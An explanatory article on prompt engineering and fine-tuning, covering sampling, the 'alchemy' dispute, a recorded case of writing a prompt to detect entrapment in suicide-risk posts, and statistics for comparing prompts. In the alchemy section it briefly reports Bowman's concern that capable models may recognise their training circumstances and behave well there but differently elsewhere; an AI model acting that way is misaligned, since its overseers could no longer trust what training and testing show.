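# Prompt engineering and fine-tuning of language models: what is known, what is guesswork, and the research to make them systematic

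## What prompting and fine-tuning are, and why they are called a craft

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces text likely to come next. People get useful work out of one mainly by changing the text it receives, which is prompt engineering, or by training it further on material they choose, which is fine-tuning. For example, a company that wants to sort its customer emails might write a page of instructions and attach a few sorted emails, or it might train the model on thousands of emails that its staff have already sorted. Practitioners learn both skills mostly by trial and error, and computer scientists have argued for years over whether this is a failing or just how new engineering begins.

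### From prompt to text

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, the probability of token $w_i$ given everything before it. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) reduce generation to two steps: computing this distribution and sampling a token from it. Software then adds the token to the text and runs the model again. The prompt comes first in the text, so it shifts every distribution that follows. In a textbook example from Stanford, the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the answer so far is "Charles", so the most probable next token is likely to be "Darwin". The same method can classify text if one gives the model "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and checks whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability.

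A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the software picks. The model first assigns each token a raw score $z(w)$, and the temperature $T$ enters when the software turns scores into probabilities, as in the formula from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture:

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{z(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z(w')/T}}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T = 0.5$ the highest-scoring token rises to about 87% and the lowest falls below 2%, while at $T = 2$ the probabilities move closer together, to about 51%, 31% and 19%. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, warn that very peaked distributions give repetitive text and very flat ones give incoherent text.

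At temperature 0, a model by convention always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still return varying answers at this setting, even though it should make answers repeatable. The main cause is that servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. When two tokens are nearly tied, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows can then differ too.

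### Changing the input and changing the model

The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the output, the model is a distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Prompting changes $x$ and leaves $\theta$ alone. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$, in many small steps of the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

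where $L$ measures how badly the model does on the training material, the gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which $L$ rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. A prompt therefore has to accompany every request, whereas a fine-tuned model carries the change with it, including into requests that its trainers never thought about.

Pretraining, the first and largest round of training, adjusts the model's weights until it predicts well how samples of human-written text continue. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, notes that, as a result, a model with no other training tends to continue an instruction instead of carrying it out. Developers fix this with post-training, which covers all training after pretraining and comes in two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example inputs paired with the outputs they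 want, and the model learns to match those outputs. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 58 text-based prompting techniques and tried to standardise much of the field's vocabulary. A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. A prompt template is the fixed part, with a slot for each new case, such as "Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}". Few-shot examples are solved cases placed in the prompt. For example, "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:" is enough to request a Spanish translation without any instruction. A prompt without solved cases is zero-shot. Researchers often say that a model "learns" from few-shot examples, but Schulhoff and colleagues consider this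 misleading because the examples may only identify a task that the model already met in its training data. Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, and a reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of thought without being asked.

To compare two prompts or two fine-tuned models, one has to count errors, and for sorting tasks the usual counts are precision and recall. Suppose 100 emails include 20 complaints, and the model flags 25 emails, of which 15 really are complaints. Precision is the share of flags that were right, 15/25 or 0.60. Recall is the share of complaints that the model caught, 15/20 or 0.75. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low:

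$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

Accuracy here is 85%, but a model that never flagged anything would score 80%. In a real case, Schulhoff and colleagues used a GPT-4 prompt to screen papers for their survey and measured 89% precision and 75% recall against 100 hand-labelled papers, an F1 of 81%. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is often wrong in practice. Someone screening for fraud, for example, may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

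### How the practice arose

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) would summarise a text if the user added "TL;DR" at the end. Prompting took off in 2020 with GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. According to Bowman, GPT-3's developers appear to have discovered how well this worked on practical tasks only after training the model, and researchers found that the model could benefit from chain of thought several months after its broad public release.

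*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) traces what happened next. In 2022 Wei and colleagues raised models' mathematics scores by including worked reasoning, or chain of thought, in the few-shot examples. Kojima and colleagues then reported that adding "let's think step by step" could raise scores without any examples. Chat models also appeared that year, most notably ChatGPT, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow requests. Users could now simply ask a question, whereas GPT-3 had required them to write an unfinished text whose natural continuation was the answer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were later trained to produce a chain of thought without being prompted for one.

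Holtzman and Tan see a pattern in this: someone discovers a technique by prompting, developers build it into training, and people stop calling it prompting. They also credit prompting with first unlocking nearly every major capability of language models. That seems too generous, since in their own examples users could rely on the discovery only after further training. But the pattern looks right, and it means practitioners may keep adding a phrase to their prompts long after training has made it redundant.

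### The alchemy dispute

The complaint that this work is a craft is older than prompting. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at the machine-learning conference NIPS and told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that the field was accumulating tricks that worked well but that few people understood. Facebook's Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has nearly always come before theory, as telescopes came before optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. By his account, researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, even though they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training them would converge.

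In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical methods are valuable and said that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers learn what the best practitioners knew by feel. He and Ben Recht, his co-author on the prize-winning paper, added in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that rigour meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", with controlled experiments like those physicists run. They said "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort.

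So the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Rahimi and Recht asked for controlled experiments, which engineers can run long before there is a theory. LeCun's history is a good argument against banning methods that lack a theory, but Rahimi and Recht did not propose a ban, and the history does not address their request for experiments.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, asks why the label stuck to deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and never to medicine, which also uses treatments it cannot fully explain. He offers two reasons, and both apply to fine-tuning. First, a doctor can usually place a question at some level, such as the cell or the organ, while a researcher with a malfunctioning network often cannot tell whether to look at single neurons, the training data or the training procedure. Second, the features a network learns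 rarely correspond to anything a person can name.

For language models, the best-known version of the charge is Bowman's claim that "there are no reliable techniques for steering the behavior of LLMs". He meant that prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produce useful systems but cannot guarantee appropriate behaviour in every situation a model will meet. He expected more capable models to learn the intended behaviour more readily, but also to be better at recognising the circumstances of their training, so that they may behave well there and differently elsewhere.

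Some of this is now measurable. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on requests of increasing precision, from a general aim (be enthusiastic), through a manner (sound celebratory), to an exact detail (use the word "hooray"). Another model scored the answers from 0 to 4 on whether they hit the target, followed the instruction and read well. Scores for methods that alter the model's internal activations while it runs fell sharply at the most precise level, and on Google's Gemma-2-9B two of the three methods dropped below 0.1. Prompting scored around 3 throughout. That is better than Bowman's sentence might suggest, but the models are small by 2026 standards and an average of 3 out of 4 is far from a guarantee.

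Schulhoff and colleagues called prompting a "black art" after an accidental change to a prompt improved its results for no reason they could find. They also wrote that people cajole these systems rather than program them. Two years later, *Context Engineering* (2026) still described prompting as a craft rather than an engineering discipline. Holtzman and Tan object that such remarks conflate two activities. Prompt engineering, as they define it, is the search for the best prompt for one model and one task, without any claim about why that prompt works best. Prompt science uses prompts as experiments and must make falsifiable claims, for example that a given phrase raises accuracy on mathematics problems. This distinction lets researchers check the complaint one claim at a time instead of applying it to the whole field.

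### Four tests of a systematic practice

Four questions help judge advice about prompting or fine-tuning: do other people get the same result, can one predict it before trying it, can anyone explain it, and does it hold on other models? The first three match Nguyen's criteria for scientific understanding, which are that results be reproducible, predictable and explainable. Nguyen treats the fourth as part of predictability, but practitioners who change models every few months need it as a separate criterion.

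Bowman reports that OpenAI accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, a key overall measure of its performance, by fitting a trend to small models that together used about 0.1% of the final model's resources. But OpenAI could not tell from this forecast which skills would appear, and Bowman compares buying a bigger model to buying a mystery box. A user choosing between two prompt wordings, or two sets of fine-tuning examples, also needs to predict specific abilities, which is harder than predicting overall performance.

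Schulhoff and colleagues warn in their survey that techniques may not carry over to other models, problems or datasets. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) discusses the view that findings tied to one model or release date never add up to lasting knowledge, and recommends broad principles instead of fixed wordings, such as that every element of a prompt should serve a purpose. Such principles probably do carry over to other models, partly because they are so general, but a practitioner who follows them still has to find out by trial which elements help.

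It is easier to propose an explanation of why a method works than to test it. Jacob Steinhardt, writing in *ACM Queue*, gives the example of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers during training. Its inventors speculated about why it helps, later papers repeated their explanation as well known, and some subsequent work suggests that it is wrong. Steinhardt admits that he has published an untested explanation himself. An explanation can be tested only if it implies something new that an experiment could contradict. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, think such explanations are coming. They concede that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, but they point to a growing set of simple laws and solvable cases. The theory they expect describes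 averages over the training process, so it is more likely to help with choosing a learning rate than with wording a prompt. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, survey theoretical work on language models and conclude that researchers still have to treat the models largely as black boxes.

Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of reproduction. In the first, repeating the same experiment should give statistically similar numbers. In the second, a changed set-up should still support the same conclusion. The difference matters for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks models to reason step by step. Kojima and colleagues reported that it produced an average accuracy gain of 35.93%. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) repeated the comparison on its own set of models and reasoning benchmarks. With all models pooled, the largest gain on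 any benchmark was 2.78%, too small to distinguish from chance ($p = .18$). Newer models often write out their reasoning without being asked, which would shrink the gain, but the study reports the same result for the older GPT-3.5. The finding did not hold when the models and benchmarks changed, but that does not show that the original measurements were wrong.

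## A recorded case of writing a prompt by hand

In 2024 Schulhoff and colleagues found no detailed guidance in the research literature on how to develop a prompt, so they recorded an expert developing one. Their account, in *The Prompt Report*, covers 47 steps and about 20 hours of work, including the failed attempts.

### The survey

*The Prompt Report* is mainly a systematic survey, meaning that its team looked for papers by a fixed procedure instead of picking the ones they knew. The team, led from the University of Maryland, searched three databases for 44 keywords and found 4,247 distinct records. Human reviewers sorted a first sample of 1,661 papers, keeping work on prompts made of ordinary words and dropping work on training models. Two people independently reviewed 300 of these and agreed on 92%. The team sorted the rest with its own GPT-4 screening prompt, which left 1,565 papers.

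The Prompt Report sorts 58 text-based techniques into six families and catalogues 40 more for images, audio and other media. It does not claim that the techniques work. Its authors tested only six, using GPT-3.5 on 2,800 multiple-choice questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without giving examples lowered accuracy in that test, and they could not say why.

### The task

For the case study, the expert had to write a prompt that detects "entrapment" in posts by people at risk of suicide. Entrapment is the wish to escape an unbearable situation combined with the belief that every way out is blocked. It is the most important predictor in assessments of Suicide Crisis Syndrome, a state of acute distress that often precedes suicidal behaviour. The authors hoped that software that could detect entrapment in writing would support clinicians' judgement.

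The posts came from a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts seek support from peers. Two trained coders labelled 221 of them as showing entrapment or not. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so they disagreed about some posts. The expert, who was also the paper's lead author and had written a widely used prompting guide, received a short briefing and 121 labelled posts for developing the prompt. The team held back the other 100 for a final test.

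At first he could not get a label at all. When he asked GPT-4 what entrapment meant, its answer did not match the briefing, so he put a ten-line description into every later prompt. The model then tended to offer mental health advice instead of classifying the post, until he switched to another version, GPT-4-32K. A model's safety training can therefore determine whether it is usable for a sensitive task, however capable it is otherwise.

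### From 0.40 to 0.53

The main steps had these scores on the development posts:

| Prompt | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of entrapment, no examples | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Description and ten labelled examples | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Description, email, "explicit only" rule, one example with reasoning | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| The same without the email | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
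| Description, rule, email pasted twice, no examples | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| The same with ten examples with reasoning | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Best prompt without the second copy of the email | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Best prompt with other names in the email | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Best prompt, average over three orders of the examples | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

The first working prompt caught every true case, but three out of four flags were false alarms. Adding ten examples helped a little. The expert then studied one mistake, a post by someone facing eviction that the model had flagged and the coders had not. He added this post to the prompt with a note that its language was not explicit enough. He also added an email he had received about the goals of the project, and an instruction to flag only people who explicitly say they feel trapped. These changes cut recall from 0.91 to 0.33.

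He got his best prompt by working more systematically. He asked the model to label each of ten posts. If the label was right, he asked "Why?", and if it was wrong, he gave the correct label and asked the model to explain that instead. He then added each post to the prompt with the explanation and the correct label, and F1 rose to 0.53. The paper's step-by-step account gives this prompt a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.38, but its summary of the case swaps the two. F1 is the same either way, but the step-by-step figures fit the neighbouring prompts, most of which also flagged too many posts.

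None of the prompts he later wrote by hand scored higher on the development posts. A prompt with twenty such examples scored 0.49. Spelling out "Question", "Reasoning" and "Answer" instead of using initials gave 0.48 and raised the share of outputs that his software could not read from about 11% to about 16%.

Some of the results had no evident explanation. While building an earlier version, the expert had accidentally pasted the email in twice, which led to the "black art" remark. When he removed the extra copy from his best prompt, F1 fell to 0.45. When he restored it but replaced the names in the email with random ones, F1 was again 0.45. Using three copies of the description, rule and email gave 0.47. He also tried the ten examples in two other orders, and both times the model stopped answering in the required format.

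### What the scores can support

Schulhoff and colleagues present the case as an illustration of how an expert works, not as an empirical contribution to solving the problem. Their caution is justified, because the scores are hard to compare. Running the same prompt again could change F1 by as much as 0.04, even at temperature 0, and the paper reports only the first run of each technique. Removing the duplicate email lowered F1 by about twice that, which is probably more than run-to-run noise, though single runs are not enough to be sure. The expert also scored the prompts on different sets of posts, using all 121 development posts for the first prompt, the 111 that he had not used as examples for the second, and 101 for some later ones.

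One step suggests the variation was sometimes larger than 0.04. The expert took his best prompt and counted every unreadable answer as a "no". This rule cannot add flags, yet the reported precision and recall imply roughly 30% more flags than before. Either the model's answers or the set of posts must also have changed, so the fall in F1 from 0.53 to 0.42 is little evidence of the rule's effect.

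The last experiment used DSPy, which searches for a good prompt automatically. Its best prompt reached an F1 of 0.548 on the test set, and the paper reports that it did much better there than the expert's prompts. That score is not comparable with the expert's 0.53, which comes from the development posts, where he had tried dozens of variants and kept the best. The paper gives his test scores only in a chart. DSPy also ran on a different version of GPT-4, so some of its advantage may come from the model. Its best prompt included neither the email nor the "explicit only" rule, so it is doubtful that either was necessary.

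The hundred test posts also contain few true cases. DSPy's precision of 0.385 and recall of 0.952 are possible only if 21 posts showed entrapment and its prompt flagged 52 posts, including 20 of those 21. Missing one more would have lowered recall by almost five percentage points. A program that answered "yes" to every post would have had an F1 of about 0.35. The test makes it plausible that software can match an expert at this work, but it would be too small to measure the size of any advantage even if the model had not changed.

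The expert had also drifted away from what the clinicians wanted. He added the "explicit only" rule to reduce false alarms, and it stayed in his best prompt. But clinical experts who reviewed the posts found that people can express entrapment without saying that they feel trapped. F1 was also a doubtful target, since missing a person at risk may be much worse than a false alarm. The first prompt missed nobody in the development set, while the highest-scoring one missed about one true case in seven. More test posts would not have corrected this, because the expert was improving a number that did not match the purpose. The paper's main lesson, and the best-supported conclusion of the case, is that whoever writes the prompt should work with people who know the subject throughout.

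### How people write and record prompts at work

Other people who write prompts show similar habits. In *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, Desmond and Brachman (2024) analysed 2023 logs from an internal IBM platform, covering 57 editing sessions that averaged 43 minutes and contained 1,523 edits in total. The most common edit reworded part of the prompt without really changing its meaning. In 22% of edits the user changed several things at once, and about a fifth of edits came with a change of model or other setting, which makes it hard to tell what caused any improvement. Users undid or redid an earlier edit in 11% of cases, perhaps because they could not remember how it had turned out. Desmond and Brachman chose long sessions with many edits, so these figures describe persistent efforts rather than everyday use.

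The difficulty does not seem to disappear with practice. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts*, interviewed 20 developers and concluded that the work is "rapid and unsystematic". Several developers fixed faults by trying random changes, and even those who had written dozens of prompts struggled to predict what a model would do. The developers also disagreed about whether to include examples in prompts. Nine included them to improve results, while three thought the model would copy them too closely. Either belief could be right for a particular task, but a developer who relies on impressions has no good way to find out.

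Some of these developers also had trouble recalling earlier versions and their outputs. They kept records in text files, spreadsheets or Git, a system that stores successive versions of code. These records are most useful when they include the reason for each change. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) collected 204 notes about prompt changes from software projects, but had to set aside a group that gave little information about why the programmer made the change.

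*Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 74 software professionals in May 2025 and found that 46% never reuse a prompt and only 11% do so regularly. Three respondents followed their organisation's standards, while 34 followed no guidelines. Most stopped refining a prompt when the output seemed "good enough". This may be sensible for someone who wants help with one piece of code. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* recommends a plain request for familiar, low-stakes tasks, and more structure for prompts that people will reuse or that could cause serious errors.

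Prompts inside software belong to the second group, because they run repeatedly on new inputs. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 of them from public code on GitHub and used a language model to label their parts. On average, a prompt contained about seven blocks of instructions or information, and a third of all blocks were constraints. Some prompts had as many as 155 separate rules. Assigning the model a role, such as "you are an expert accountant", made up over 45% of the techniques they counted, even though other researchers have reported limited effect on newer models. Prompts in public code may differ from those that companies run privately.

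The best figures for systems in actual use come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Among 53 deployed systems, 79% had prompts that people wrote by hand, more than half of them with help from a language model, and 9% used a prompt optimiser. The developers interviewed preferred methods they could control and understand. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark set, meaning a collection of tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons of versions. The expert in the suicide-risk case, who had 121 labelled posts, was better equipped than most of these teams. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and the exact shares may have changed since 2025.

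*From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, describes prompt engineering in software development as still largely informal. It lists what a team might store with each prompt: its goal, the exact model version, all instructions, context and examples, the criteria for judging outputs, and known limitations. The list comes from a workshop exercise with six participants, so it is a proposal and not a finding about what works. But the suicide-risk case shows why it is reasonable. Schulhoff and colleagues documented their steps far more fully than most practitioners do, yet they withheld the email because it was not meant for a wide audience, so nobody else can rerun the best prompt exactly.

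De Martino and colleagues also propose regression tests, which check after every change to a prompt or model that earlier behaviour still holds. Software engineers have long used such tests on ordinary code, where the same input normally gives the same output. But rerunning an unchanged prompt can move its score by 0.04, so a team must first decide how large a drop counts as a failure.

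## Testing whether one prompt is better than another

To tell whether a new prompt is better than the old one, a team has to know how far scores move by chance. A sound test has five steps:

1. Define the score, including what counts as a correct answer and how often the model must get a question right to pass it.
2. Divide the labelled examples into a development set, for trying out prompts, and a test set, which nobody touches until the final check.
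3. Run each question several times, because the model's answers vary.
4. Give both prompts the same questions and compare the results question by question.
5. Report the difference with an interval that reflects the chance variation.

### How far a single score can be off

Suppose a prompt gets 60% of 198 questions right. These questions are a sample of all those the team could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to measure this. If $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of questions, the standard error is

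$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{198}} \approx 0.035$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 6.8 points here, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. Halving that range would take four times as many questions.

The formula holds only if the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on one such test, DROP. Several emails from the same customer could cause the same problem.

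The formula also works badly on small sets. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025), 95% intervals calculated this way from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a prompt gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the prompt were certain never to fail. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from about 84% to 100%.

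F1 needs its own method for estimating uncertainty because it is not an average over questions. Bowyer and colleagues provide a Bayesian method that initially treats all mixes of hits, misses and false alarms as equally likely, then updates on the observed counts. For the F1 of 0.548 that DSPy's best prompt reached on 100 posts in the suicide-risk case, the interval is roughly 0.40 to 0.67. Using another language model to mark the answers adds more uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in two applications.

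### What repeating a question can fix

A score varies partly because of which questions the team happened to choose and partly because of which answers the model happened to give. With $K$ answers to each of $n$ questions,

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

where each $V$ is the variance from that source. Repeating questions therefore shrinks only the second term. In Miller's worked example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, four answers per question halve the total variance compared with one answer, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it.

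Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to make the answers vary less, because this changes what the test measures. For example, if a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from one third to certainty across a set of true-or-false questions, it averages 67% at the normal temperature. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, and the average rises to 75%. A team should test at the temperature it will use. If the answer is a single token, the team can use the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the answer noise without any repeats.

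### Comparing prompts on the same questions

Suppose prompt A gets 119 of 198 questions right (60%) and prompt B gets 131 (66%). From these totals alone, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +16, so B may be no better.

Now suppose the team looks at individual questions and finds that the prompts had the same result on 174 of them. B alone was right on 18, and A alone on 6. The standard error becomes

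$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{198}\left(\frac{18+6}{198} - \left(\frac{18-6}{198}\right)^2\right)} \approx 0.024$$

and the interval runs from about +1 to +11. The same answers now favour B. The paired comparison is sharper because a hard question tends to be hard under both prompts, so its difficulty cancels out when one subtracts the two results.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing and averaging help on real tests, using many pairs of models. When Wang treated the scores of two typical models as unrelated, they had to differ by 11 points on a set of 164 programming problems for the result to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions lowered this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowered it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helped so much because, once the questions were paired, answer noise was usually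 larger than question noise. Two prompts for one model probably agree even more often than two models do, so these methods may help at least as much when comparing prompts.

To plan a test, one can turn the calculation round and ask how many questions it takes to detect a true difference $\delta$. Miller gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

when both sides have the same answer noise $\sigma^2$ and the same number of repeats. Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true difference from question to question. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With plausible values and no answer noise at all, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. With 198 questions and realistic answer noise, the smallest difference one can reliably detect is about 13 points with one answer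 per question and about 7.5 with ten. Many teams have fewer examples than this, so they cannot measure most of the improvements they are likely to make.

### Do rude prompts work better?

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, tested whether politeness affects accuracy but ignored question noise. They put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite openings to 84.8% with very rude ones such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", a difference of two questions out of 50. Their significance tests compared the ten run scores for each tone. Such tests can show that the model did better on these 50 questions, but not that it would do better on others.

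The gap almost vanished when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the 50 questions in a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*. Very polite prompts scored 82.2% and very rude ones 82.6%. On 570 other questions, they scored 81.0% and 81.2%. Since the result did not hold even on the original questions, the ten original runs probably missed some of the variation between sessions. Tone did matter for two cheaper models. Opening the prompt with heavy flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by about 10 points, and opening it with threats lowered GPT-5 nano's by 11.

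Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used the better design in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, measuring paired differences on 1,446 questions with three models. Of their 54 comparisons between tones on individual subjects, four had intervals that excluded zero, when about three would do so by chance if tone had no effect. All four favoured the neutral wording, so a small effect is possible, but there is no sign that rudeness helps.

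### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 questions and each prompt would get 60% right in the long run. The standard error of each score is 4.9 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 69%, and the team will mistake 9 points of chance variation for a real gain.

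Nine points is the figure for independent errors. Prompts that face the same questions share some of their luck, since an easy set raises all their scores together. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that allows for this:

$$\text{overstatement} = (1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores across the $K$ prompts, $h^2$ is the share of the scores' variance that reflects real differences in quality, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve (1.03 for four prompts, 1.87 for 20). If luck shared by all the prompts accounts for half the variance of each score, $\sigma$ falls from 4.9 to 3.5 points and the overstatement falls from 9 to about 6.5. The overstatement is smaller still if the prompts really differ, because part of the winner's lead then reflects real quality.

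Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 fresh questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

The main reason for a separate test set is that choosing the highest-scoring prompt on the development examples biases its score, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains. This happens even though prompting, unlike fine-tuning, cannot make the model memorise those examples. A team that edits the prompt after each disappointing test result and then tests again has turned the test set into a second development set.

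Even a small test set helps. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get more from a limited supply of fresh questions. The method starts with a fixed shortlist of prompts. It splits the questions at random many times, each time using one part to decide how to weight the prompts and the other to score that choice, then averages the scores. The average estimates how well this way of choosing performs, with an interval that includes the uncertainty of the choice itself.

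With very few examples, selection can do harm. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) reports about a 27% chance that selecting a prompt this way lowered accuracy by about 13% compared with the average prompt. Testing every pair of candidates also raises the chance of a false alarm. Four candidates make six pairs, and if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 26%, according to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026). The risk grows with the number of candidates, since twenty prompts make 190 pairs.

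### Wharton's test of format and politeness

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) used repeated questions and paired comparisons to test some common prompting advice. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, they gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and ran every question 100 times with each of four prompts at temperature 0. The baseline prompt asked for the correct answer and told the model how to format it. A second prompt left out the format instruction. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

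They used three thresholds for counting a question as passed, which required the model to be right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. The strictest threshold suits work where no error is tolerable, and the loosest suits a system that queries the model several times and takes the majority answer. Some AI researchers instead count a question as passed if any one of 100 attempts is right, but random guessing would meet that standard on almost every question.

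The differences in the share of questions passed, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | Model | All 100 runs | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline minus no format instruction | GPT-4o | 8.6 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 12.1 | 10.1 | −1.5 |
| "I order" minus "Please" | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 1.5 | 0.5 | −6.6 |

Removing the format instruction thus lowered scores by 8.6 and 12.1 points at the strictest threshold and made no detectable difference at the loosest. The strict threshold magnifies small changes in consistency. A model that gets a question right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing all 100 runs, but a model that gets it right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance. A single answer that the marking software could not read would fail the question, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models reasoned worse.

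It is also unclear whether the format instruction was responsible. Meincke and colleagues describe the "Please" and "I order" prompts as changes to the opening words, which suggests that both kept the format instruction. But at the strictest threshold, both did about as badly as the prompt without it. Either these two prompts also lacked the instruction, or changing the opening words hurt performance about as much as removing the instruction did.

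"Please" and "I order" performed almost the same overall. The only significant difference was on GPT-4o mini at the loosest threshold, where "Please" scored 6.6 points higher (p = 0.006). This is weak evidence, because the report contains 36 comparisons of prompts and the p-values were not corrected for multiple testing.

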